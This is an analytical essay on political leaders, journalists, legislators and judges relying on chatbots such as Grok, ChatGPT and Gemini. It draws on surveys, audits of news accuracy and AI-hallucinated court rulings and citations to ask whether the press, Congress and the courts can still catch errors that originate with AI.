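Congress did not authorise the raid. In a letter to Trump dated 28 October, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, complained first that he had consulted "Grok—but not Congress" (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked whether he had really sought Grok's advice on official business, and told him that the law required him to preserve any such conversations.

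They were relying on the Presidential Records Act, under which the United States owns the documents that a president and his close staff create or receive while carrying out their duties. Raskin and Garcia argue that this covers both what a president types into a chatbot and what he gets back. Their request extends to his advisers, and to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok. They also wanted to know whether staff may enter classified information and who outside the government can read the conversations. The second point applies directly to the Maduro question, because anyone who could read it would have learned that the president was thinking about a capture weeks before it happened. (Whether an owner could also influence a chatbot's answers is a separate matter.)

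The White House did not immediately reply to AFP, but an official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. That leaves open whether it considers a chat with Grok such a record. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) notes that the letter requested a briefing by 11 November and that Raskin and Garcia would be in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House. Democrats won it, and from January 2027 they will be able to issue subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents or testimony.

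The press found the story, and the opposition followed it up within a month. They could not correct the forecast, because the event it concerned had happened nine months earlier. They could still find out whether the president now consults Grok about other countries.

### European leaders and ministers

Politicians in Europe have mostly disclosed their use of chatbots themselves, often with some pride. In March 2023, Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, introduced an AI "adviser" called Ion, meant to gather public opinion from social media and report it to the government. Two months later the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, gave a speech to parliament and then revealed that ChatGPT had written part of it, because she wanted legislators to think about the technology. Neither case shows a leader depending on an AI for facts.

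In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat quite often to get a second opinion. He would ask what others had done, and whether the government should think the complete opposite. These are sensible questions because they can bring out disagreement. Critics objected, including Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, who said, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." His spokesman said that Kristersson did not share sensitive information and used the answers only as a rough guide. The interview included none of his exchanges with the chatbots, so the debate was about whether a prime minister should use one at all, and nobody could judge whether he had been advised well.

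Britain has let outsiders see more. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in a January 2025 interview that he used ChatGPT. The magazine *New Scientist* asked for his conversations under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request documents from public bodies. His department refused the first request because the records mixed official and personal use, but it released the official ones in March after the magazine narrowed its request.

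Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small British firms were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" meant. The reasons it listed for slow adoption included a lack of government support, so in this case a minister received mild criticism of his own government. The department said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he got from officials. Unusually, journalists could read both the questions and the answers, and they found little harm in them.

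Later requests were refused. In 2025 *New Scientist* also tried to find out how officials were using Redbox, a chatbot the government built for its staff. Officials would not say whether the prime minister, Keir Starmer, was receiving advice prepared with it.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has described using AI for hours a day, but his ministry says he does not use it "as minister". Both statements can be true if he uses only a private account or counts it all as personal research. The advice would be no less influential, because he would still bring what he had read to the office. The distinction between private and official use was designed to protect a politician's family messages, but with chatbots it can also hide the source of a policy.

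### Advice that reaches leaders through their staff

A leader can depend on a chatbot without using one, if the officials who write the leader's briefings use it. This is harder to detect than direct use, because even the leader may not know about it.

The most famous suspected case remains unproven. On 2 April 2025 Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world. The rates for the countries with which the United States had large trade deficits followed a simple formula:

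tariff = ½ × (US trade deficit with the country / US imports from the country)

with a minimum of 10%. The United States had imported about $28 billion of goods from Indonesia and had a deficit of about $18 billion, which gives 64%, and half of that is 32%. Within hours, people online found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all suggested something similar when asked for an easy way to set tariffs that would even out trade deficits. This is weak evidence that officials had asked a chatbot. Dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest way of charging more to countries with larger deficits, and a tired official could have come up with it too.

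Critics could correct the formula without knowing where it came from because the administration had published its method. Within days, Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, pointed out that the administration had used the wrong figure for one term. The term was meant to measure how far tariffs raise import prices, but the figure was for retail prices, which rise much less. With the right figure, the calculated rates would fall to about a quarter of their level, and Indonesia would pay the 10% minimum.

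The administration did not adopt the correction. Trump paused most of the higher rates on 9 April, after bond prices fell sharply. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down because the emergency law he had used does not authorise them. The court would have ruled the same way if the arithmetic had been correct.

The evidence of AI use is stronger for a report on children's health that a commission under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published in May 2025. A week later the news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not seem to exist. *The Washington Post* then found that some references contained markers that OpenAI's software leaves. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a new version with different references but the same conclusions. Reporters could catch these errors because anyone can check whether a study exists. A chatbot's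 wrong summary of a real study would have been harder to catch.

The error with the highest stakes was in a secret intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Raskin and Garcia's letter describes a CNN story from September 2026 about the error. According to the intelligence report, the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept it. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Raskin and Garcia reasonably add that boarding the ship could have led to a war with China.

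Colleagues inside the government caught that mistake. The press, Congress and the courts could not have caught it in time because none of them knew of the report. Those colleagues were not a check in the strict sense, but this is the only one of these cases in which someone is known to have corrected a chatbot's error before a leader or commander acted on it. The correction depended on someone asking where a claim had come from and having time to do so.

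The letter also mentions an American strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed at least 123 children. Bloomberg attributed the strike partly to the military's "overreliance" on AI. "AI" could refer to many kinds of software here, so this does not show that a chatbot advised anyone.

### What came out, and when

| Who used the chatbot | How the public found out | Delay | Did anyone correct the answer? |
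|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, on Cabinet attendance | He posted the answer | None | Yes, publicly and within hours, but he kept his view |
| Trump, on Venezuela | Unnamed officials told TIME | Nine months after the raid | No |
| Kristersson, for second opinions | He told a newspaper | Unknown | No, because nobody saw the answers |
| Kyle, on AI adoption and other subjects | Interview, then a freedom of information request | About two months from interview to release | Journalists could read the answers and found little to correct |
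| Wildberger, for hours a day | His own account | Unknown | No, because nobody saw the answers |
| Kennedy's commission (probable) | Reporters checked the references | One week | Yes, the references but not the conclusions |
| Author of the report on the Chinese ship | CNN's sources | Not public | Yes, inside the government and before any action |

Outsiders could correct an answer only when they had the text. Lee released his because he thought doing so would help him, Kyle's department because the law required it, and Kennedy's commission had published a report. In the other cases, outsiders learned at most the subject of the conversation. A journalist who knows that Kristersson asks chatbots for second opinions can write about the habit, but cannot tell him that a particular answer was wrong.

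The list is also a biased sample. It includes only politicians who disclosed their chatbot use, whose officials disclosed it, or whose staff left traces of it in a document. It would miss a leader who consults a chatbot alone and tells nobody, and that leader is the most at risk of epistemic capture. The known cases are therefore probably milder than the unknown ones. But none of them is a proven instance of an elected leader making a serious mistake because of a chatbot, even though many political reporters are looking for one.

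Kyle's prompts are still the best evidence that a law can make these conversations public, and the later refusals show how easily a government can go back to keeping them secret. Americans may have to wait longer, because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president himself and the public can generally start requesting a president's records only five years after he leaves office, which for Trump would mean 2034. A subpoena from the new House could produce the Grok conversations sooner, if somebody saved them.

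## Do journalists still have sources of their own?

In the South Korean dispute over Cabinet meetings, the *Chosun Ilbo* asked Gemini its own question and also looked up who had attended past meetings. The president had already consulted Gemini, so its reply was a second opinion from the same source. The attendance count gave the paper new evidence about the dispute that didn't depend on a chatbot.

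The press can correct a leader who relies on an AI adviser only if enough of its work resembles the count. Many journalists now use the same products as the politicians they report on. The Australian media services company Medianet (2026) found that 54% of the country's journalists use generative AI (software such as chatbots that produces text or images), up from 37% in 2024. ChatGPT was their most common tool, at 66%, followed by Gemini at 35%. Lee consults Gemini, and Kristersson and Kyle have used ChatGPT.

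### How much AI goes into each step of a story

The most careful survey is the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*. The institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asked a broadly representative sample of 1,004 British journalists how often they used AI for each of 31 tasks. Of these journalists, 56% used it for work at least once a week. The table shows the share who used it for particular tasks at least once a month.

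| Step | Task | Share using AI at least monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a story | Thinking up ideas | 16% |
| Gathering facts | Transcribing or captioning recordings | 49% |
| Gathering facts | Translating | 33% |
| Gathering facts | Researching a story | 22% |
| Checking | Verifying facts or assessing sources | 12% |
| Writing | Copy-editing | 30% |
| Writing | Writing headlines or other parts of an article | 16% |
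| Writing | Writing a first draft | 10% |
| Distributing | Laying out pages, moderating comments | Rare |

The answers date from August to November 2024, and the institute counted simple automation as AI, so the table is a rough guide to the use of chatbots today.

A reporter who uses software to transcribe an interview still gets her facts from the person she interviewed and can check the transcript against the recording, but if she asks a chatbot for the background to a story, she gets her facts from the chatbot. In 2024 only 4% of British journalists used AI for story research every day. The habit has probably spread since, because Medianet's 2026 figures put background research (45%) and summarising documents (50%) among the top uses in Australia. The Reuters Institute suggests that some journalists do not feel comfortable telling colleagues about it. Story research ranked fourth among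 the tasks for which British journalists used AI themselves, but eighth among the tasks for which they knew their newsroom used it.

Other surveys found higher AI use. In *Journalism in the AI era*, a report for the Thomson Reuters Foundation (Radcliffe, 2025), 81.7% of 221 journalists surveyed in the Global South and emerging economies used AI tools. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by Cision, a public relations company. Only a fifth used no AI, down from a third a year earlier. These totals are a poor measure of dependence, because a journalist who uses AI to transcribe one interview a year counts as a user. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms* (Mayhew, 2026) describes the Future Newsrooms Study, which surveyed 448 people, mostly editors and executives, from newsrooms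 in 86 countries. They named transcription and translation as the most common use, at 78%. Only 10% let AI agents, which carry out a task without step-by-step instructions, do that work.

According to these figures, most journalists use AI to process material they already have, and a growing minority use it to learn about the world. The second group's work is less useful for correcting a leader.

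### How much of the newspaper a machine wrote

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined published articles, so its results don't depend on what journalists are willing to admit in surveys. It covered 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and another 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing, or 9.1% in all.

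Some of the team work for the company that makes Pangram, so its accuracy needs an outside check. One check uses opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody had access to a capable chatbot. Pangram flagged 5 of the 5,029 pieces, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 news articles, far fewer than the roughly 17,000 it flagged. A rival detector's labels also matched Pangram's on 88% of a sample of 1,000 articles.

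Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 used AI in 1.7% of their articles, and smaller ones in 9.3%. Two chains of mostly local papers used it in more than 15%. Among topics, conflict and war (4.3%) and crime and justice (5.2%) had some of the lowest rates, and weather had the highest. The share was 31% for articles in languages other than English, mainly Spanish.

Newspapers seldom tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues read 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed it. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers. They also checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. Of those labelled AI-generated, 41 contained at least one invented or false claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, compared with 5 of those labelled human. Newspapers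 that publish AI text may also employ fewer editors, so AI probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

In the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the share of opinion pieces with AI text rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, 4.6% of their opinion pieces contained AI text, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Regular columnists hardly used AI. Most of the users were guest writers, including senators, governors and chief executives. Readers who want an outside view of the government will therefore sometimes get an opinion piece that a politician wrote with a chatbot's help.

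Pangram classifies articles by their wording, which is a poor guide to where the facts came from. It would flag an article that ChatGPT drafted from a reporter's own interviews. If a reporter took all her facts from ChatGPT but wrote the article herself, Pangram would classify it as human. The 9.1% therefore measures AI writing, not the share of journalism that depends on AI for its information.

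AI text also reaches newspapers through the people who supply stories. Pangram labelled one article in the *Calexico Chronicle*, a small Californian paper, as human, but Russell and colleagues found an AI-generated quotation in it, which a source had probably sent to the reporter. This could be common. The University of Minnesota's *Pitching journalists with Muck Rack's The State of Journalism 2026* (2026) notes that 86% of journalists say at least some of their work began with a pitch from a public relations office, and Muck Rack (2026), which sells software to such offices, finds that 76% of their staff use generative AI.

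### Asking a chatbot about the news

Reporters who check claims with chatbots, and readers who use chatbots in place of newspapers, depend on how well chatbots handle news. The largest test of this is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They told the assistants to use each broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions.

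The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and some problem in 81%. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31% of answers, for instance when the cited page did not support the claim. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, so users got little warning of where the assistants were weak.

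Answers about simple, stable facts had the fewest problems. Not counting problems with sourcing, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 46% for why the United States had bombed Yemen, 46% for how Trump had calculated his tariffs, and 47% for the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar. A head of government is much more likely to need help with questions like the last three.

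There are reasons to discount the headline figure. The raters worked for broadcasters that compete with the assistants for audiences, and they could at least partly tell which assistant had written each answer from its style and links. A prime minister's office would also pay for a better model. The assistants were improving quickly, too. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions with significant problems fell from 51% in its first test, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second.

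The EBU does not seem to have repeated the test in 2026. In July it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Smaller tests this year have had mixed results. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots about falsehoods that foreign governments had spread. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Jordaan (2026) compares three other audits in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* and concludes that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

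Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Models gave wrong answers both before and after Full Fact published articles on the subject. A newspaper can therefore find a government's error and print the truth without reaching people who get their news from chatbots, who may include the leader. An assistant's mistakes can also damage the newspaper's reputation. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news organisation less if an AI summary of its work contained mistakes.

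### AI summaries and the cost of reporting

Even a newsroom that never uses AI can lose reporters because of it. A reader who searches for a news event may now find an AI summary above the links. If it answers the question, the reader does not visit the newspaper's site, see its advertisements or get an invitation to subscribe. The newspaper then has less money for reporting, so it collects fewer new facts, and later summaries have less to draw on.

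The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. In another of the institute's surveys, about 10% used chatbots specifically for news. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the sources it links to.

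Traffic to news sites has dropped over the same period. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, show that visits from the United States to the top news sites fell by 30% between November 2024 and August 2026. *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a *Press Gazette* analysis of the 50 largest American news sites, whose traffic fell by 37% from July 2024. Visits to CNN from search engines fell by 61% over two years. AI services sent the 50 sites only 0.4% of their visits, so they replace very little of the traffic that search engines used to send.

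Some of the fall would have happened without AI, because both comparisons start from unusually busy months. Americans elected a president in November 2024, and in July 2024 Joe Biden left the race and a gunman shot at Donald Trump. CNN also began charging some of its readers in October 2024.

Evidence about individual searches is better. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of searches without an AI summary and 8% of searches with one. At those rates, summaries would cut visits to the sites in the results by almost half, while the reporters would cost the same. The true effect could be smaller, because Google does not add summaries at random and the searches that get them may need fewer clicks anyway. The publisher of the *Daily Mail*, which wants Britain's competition regulator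 to act, told the regulator that the share of searchers who clicked on its links had fallen by as much as 89% in the worst case (*Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, Abu-Fadel 2026).

The link from lost traffic to lost reporters is the least certain part of the argument. *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Reach, which owns the *Mirror* and dozens of British local papers, plans to cut about 220 editorial jobs and create 60. Its chief content officer acknowledged that page views had fallen this year. *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs* (Brooker, 2026) reports that the *Telegraph* announced the cuts in October 2026 and spoke of becoming an "AI-powered" business. Reach may have lost readers to AI, while the *Telegraph* hopes AI will do some of the work. Two publishers are too few to show what is happening across the industry, though,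 and newspapers were shrinking long before chatbots. Pew counted about 71,000 newsroom employees at American newspapers in 2008 and about 31,000 in 2020. AI summaries have at most sped up a decline caused mainly by the loss of advertising to the internet.

The cuts could also fall on journalists who rewrite other articles rather than on those who do original reporting. If AI summaries mostly replace rewritten articles, newspapers might do better to drop them and pay for original work. Reach says it plans to do this, publish less, and judge stories by how long people spend reading them.

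Original work may not be safe either. When an attacker struck Manchester's Heaton Park Synagogue in October 2025, the *Manchester Evening News*, which Reach owns, had 28 journalists on the story, in the newsroom and at the scene. Its editor, Sarah Lester, says its coverage appeared on page eight of Google's results (*Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism*, Abu-Fadel 2026). The article that relays her complaint wrongly calls the attacker a gunman. He used a car and a knife, as the local coverage reported.

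Publishers have been slow to respond to the threat to their business. *A landmark study of AI in newsrooms* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes a field report on 160 newsroom AI projects from 2022 to 2025, which found that publishers had built the least to address this threat, although it worried them most.

### Reading what nobody could read by hand

AI has also given some reporters evidence they could not otherwise have had. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak that exposed the owners of offshore companies, contained 11.5 million files. A reporter who read one a minute for eight hours every day would need about 65 years to finish. The journalists used search software, and today's tools can also sort and summarise such material. The Global Investigative Journalism Network has run a webinar on using AI to work through such leaks.

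*Missing in Chicago*, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024, shows how the method works with public records. Two small non-profit newsrooms, City Bureau and the Invisible Institute, wanted to know how the city's police treated families who reported a relative missing. They had thousands of complaint files against officers, too many to read closely. Volunteers labelled some of the files by subject, and a machine-learning program trained on those labels picked out 54 complaints about missing-person cases over four years from the rest. The reporters then read the complaints and interviewed families. They found that some missing-person cases had probably been homicides, although police data had classed almost all of them as not criminal.

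A reporter would read and discard any irrelevant complaint the program picked out, but nobody would notice a relevant one it missed, so the count of 54 is a minimum. Neither mistake could put a false claim in the article, because the article relied on the files and the families. The program was also unrelated to the chatbots that politicians use. It learned from labels that people in Chicago had written about the city's own records, and a mayor who asked ChatGPT about missing persons would not have been drawing on the same information.

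Independent sources matter most for events abroad, where the press did worst before the Iraq war because it had few facts from anyone but officials. In December 2023 the *New York Times* used AI to search satellite pictures of southern Gaza for bomb craters. Its journalists checked the results by eye and, without needing a leak from an official, identified 208 craters that they attributed to 2,000-pound bombs, in an area where Israel had told civilians to go for safety. But satellite pictures cannot show what a foreign government intends, and a mistaken forecast of its intentions is the error most likely to lead an elected leader into an unnecessary war.

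### Original reporting and repackaging

A language model can draw only on its training text, its search results and the documents a user gives it, so it has no access to a conversation that nobody has written down. The officials who told TIME about Trump's meeting with Grok had been in the room or had spoken to people who were, and no chatbot could have reported that meeting first. Nor could a chatbot be the first to report what reporters learn from a nurse who describes a crowded ward, a soldier who photographs an empty ammunition store or a clerk who copies a memo. Reporters who find such people are still an independent source of information, even if they use AI to transcribe the interview and tidy the prose.

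A reporter can lose this independence if an official passes on a chatbot's summary as his own knowledge. She would think she had confirmed a claim with a human source, when it came from the same place as the leader's briefing. She can usually find this out by asking the official how he knows.

Much of the rest of the press rewrites press releases, agency reports and other newspapers' stories, as it did before AI made the work cheaper. Such articles can spread a correction that somebody else has found, but they will rarely contain a new one. If they rely on AI for their facts, they may also spread the mistake the leader has made. Russell and colleagues' figures suggest that small local papers are moving furthest in this direction, while the largest newspapers, which national leaders are most likely to read, use little AI text in their news pages.

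National leaders who are wrong about something reporters can see, such as a failing hospital or a bombed street, can still expect correction from journalists with facts of their own. Correction is less likely in towns whose papers have closed or now fill their pages with AI text, and a government's mistakes often appear there first. Nobody has measured what share of published news begins with a reporter who saw, heard or obtained something new. That share matters more for correcting leaders than the number of journalists who use AI, but such reporting is also the most expensive part of a newspaper to produce.

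## Do legislatures, courts and opposition parties still do their own checking?

Unlike reporters, a legislative committee can order an official to hand over documents, and a court can make a witness answer questions under oath. Those powers help against a misinformed leader only if somebody reads the documents and notices what is wrong with them, and chatbots now do part of the reading.

### Chatbots in the legislature

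Both chambers of the US Congress let members and staff use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a *Washington Post* investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and that staff were using about half of them by August 2026. The Senate is more cautious, and lets its offices use chatbots but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the AI safety debate, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026). Spending records don't help outsiders count the users, because POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan* found no entry that names Copilot.

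Congressional staff use chatbots to write speeches and press releases, sort letters from constituents and draft amendments. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions for them. That use matters most for correcting a leader, because the choice of witnesses largely determines which facts a committee hears. In AEI's *Can Congress Use AI*, Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, which helps legislatures modernise, explains that each member's office decides how much to use AI. House guidance forbids staff to give a chatbot constituents' private information or to let it finalise legislation. Most of the staff the *Post* interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House or Senate had enforced them.

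Two incidents show how casual lawmakers' use of AI has become. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama talks to ChatGPT on long drives, asking it about Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. He compared it to talking to an expert but admitted that you don't know whether it is completely right. In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida filed an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the first line of its summary contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:". Luna was unembarrassed and wrote that most staff use it.

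On 9 June 2026 Bill Oliver, an opposition member of the legislature in New Brunswick, Canada, read aloud two passages that appeared to be a chatbot's notes to its user, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607* (2026). He was speaking about the province's independent watchdogs and what the public expects of them. Daily Hive's *'Get this fossil out'* (2026) reports that one passage introduced "a more natural, flowing version of that section". Spider's Web's *Polityk miał wygłosić ważne przemówienie. Odczytał instrukcję od chatbota* (2026) adds that the recording attracted little notice until a clip spread on social media weeks later.

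Luna's aide and Oliver used a chatbot for wording, and the facts in both texts may have been sound, but both texts entered the public record before anybody had read them carefully. Tuberville's habit is closer to epistemic capture, because he is learning how two of the government's largest programmes work from a source he cannot check while driving.

In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, through Pangram, the AI detector that Russell and colleagues used on newspapers. Pangram labelled 25% of the documents from the latest three months AI-generated. Most of the AI text was in "extensions of remarks", written additions that are often congratulations or tributes. AI had largely written 26% of those but only about 3% of floor speeches, or roughly twice that share of speeches if partial help is counted. AI-written speeches were wordier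 and less specific, and they referred to particular bills less often. Decker found that AI use had no effect on the ideology of bills or on how many each member proposed.

This is mildly reassuring about what Congress enacts, but it is little evidence of what its members believe. Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying family homes while he worked on a housing bill. An answer like that can shape a law without adding any AI-written text for a detector to find. In a comment on Decker's study, the POPVOX Foundation makes a related objection, that counting bills misses any effect on oversight.

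Elsewhere, legislatures have built tools for narrower jobs. *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (Noveck, 2025) describes Brazil's Ulysses, which helps staff analyse bills, find experts and spot conflicting amendments, and a Chilean system that compares proposals with the constitution. The European Parliament's Archibot answers questions about its archives. Brazil's Senate also uses AI to group citizens' questions for witnesses. It received 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024. These questions bring in facts from people with no connection to the government, and staff still choose which ones to pass on.

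In Britain the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In September 2025 Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative MP, mocked colleagues who began speeches with "I rise to speak", which he called an Americanism and a sign of ChatGPT. Politicians also copy phrases from one another, so the phrase is weak evidence that any particular speech came from ChatGPT.

### Too many bills and too few experts

Legislators rely on chatbots partly because they have little other help. Noveck told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. That is about 415 a day for each of its 535 voting members. Committee staffs are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980. South Dakota's legislators have no full-time staff, and Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator there, uses AI for policy research, constituents' emails, speeches and legislation.

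AI may speed up the first draft of a bill but leave more work for the lawyers who have to fix it. The House Office of Legislative Counsel employs nonpartisan lawyers who turn members' ideas into bills. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reports that the office prepared 30,494 bills in the two years to January 2025, almost three times as many as members introduced. It now has 78 lawyers, 58% of them with less than ten years' service. Congressional offices and outside groups have begun sending it bills drafted by ChatGPT and Claude, and a person who has advised the office said that repairing these takes longer than drafting from scratch.

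Small mistakes by AI can be expensive. Wade Ballou, a former head of the office, expects AI to miss distinctions such as the one between a tax credit and a tax deduction. A $1,000 credit cuts a family's tax bill by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction cuts its taxable income by $1,000, which saves the family $220 at a 22% tax rate.

TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the main drafter of American tax law for much of the period after the Second World War, questioned committee staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives before writing the text. His questions exposed the politicians' assumptions while they were still easy to change. A chatbot that goes straight from a request to a finished bill skips that conversation. The post attributes only the latest stage of the decades-long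 decline in congressional capacity to AI. It suggests that Congress might recover some of the lost expertise if staff used AI repeatedly as one tool in a longer discussion of the policy and the text, rather than as the only step between an idea and a bill.

Congress also has nonpartisan research services whose knowledge doesn't depend on a chatbot. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions in confidence, the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost. They can ring a department, ask for its data and repeat its calculations. They serve both parties, so a president's allies and opponents can start from the same figures. In *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, the chairman of the Committee on House Administration noted that the law guarantees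 the CRS complete research independence.

These services have shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s, according to Noveck. Congress also closed its technology think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Moran (2026) wants Congress to rebuild it, in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*.

The CRS tried to use AI to clear its backlog of bill summaries, but fewer than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). The director, Karen Donfried, asked for $1.6 million to hire specialist staff and obtain a better-suited, confidential model. The low figure therefore reflects the tools she had, and a stronger model would probably do better. But the CRS knew the summaries were poor because its experts could judge them, whereas a senator's office that asks a chatbot for the same summary usually has nobody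 who can.

### Judges who use AI

Judges are adopting the same products, often without much guidance. A UNESCO survey published in 2024 found that 44% of judges, prosecutors and other court staff in 96 countries had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. Researchers at Northwestern University later asked a random sample of American federal judges similar questions. Of the 112 who replied, about 60% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work and 22% did so weekly or daily. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

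Some of this AI use is easy to check. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the resulting paragraph into a judgment. He already knew the law, so he could tell that the paragraph was right.

Two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers found errors in them. In June 2025 Julien Neals, in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers then told him that his opinion misstated the results of earlier cases and contained invented quotations. In July Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers pointed out that his order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

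The public learned the cause three months later, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges. Neals replied that an intern had used ChatGPT against his instructions. Wingate, who had at first blamed clerical error, replied that a law clerk had drafted the order with Perplexity. Both judges said their drafts had gone out before the usual review.

### Why a courtroom is good at catching errors

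The judges' own offices missed these mistakes, but the losing side's lawyers found them within weeks. They had an incentive to look up every case the judge cited, and could do so because judges must publish their reasons. A prime minister who acts on a chatbot's summary doesn't have to list the sources or send them to the person who will suffer most if they are wrong.

Opposing lawyers also check each other's work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made fabricated citations notorious, the airline's lawyers told the judge that they could not find decisions their opponents had cited. ChatGPT had made them up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected more than a thousand cases worldwide in which someone submitted AI-generated falsehoods to a court. These cases show that the problem is common, but also that someone caught the falsehoods each time.

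Courts also test evidence about facts. Witnesses swear to what they saw, and the other side's lawyer can ask how they know. An official who had repeated a chatbot's claim about a foreign ship would struggle to answer. In 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary proposed a rule requiring machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the reliability standard for expert witnesses.

Appeals catch some of the remaining errors. A trial judge in Georgia signed an order in a divorce case that the husband's lawyer had drafted, and it relied on court decisions that did not exist. The wife appealed, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order. If she had been unable to afford a lawyer, the order might still stand. This protection depends on a competent opponent, and many people go to court without a lawyer or do not turn up at all. Judges also rarely investigate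 a point on which both sides agree.

However, courts review few of a leader's beliefs about the world. Most judges will not rule on whether a war is wise. When the US Supreme Court upheld Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries in 2018, it declined to assess how persuasive his security reasons were. The Court ruled against his tariffs in 2026, ten months after he announced them, and based its decision on the powers that Congress had given him.

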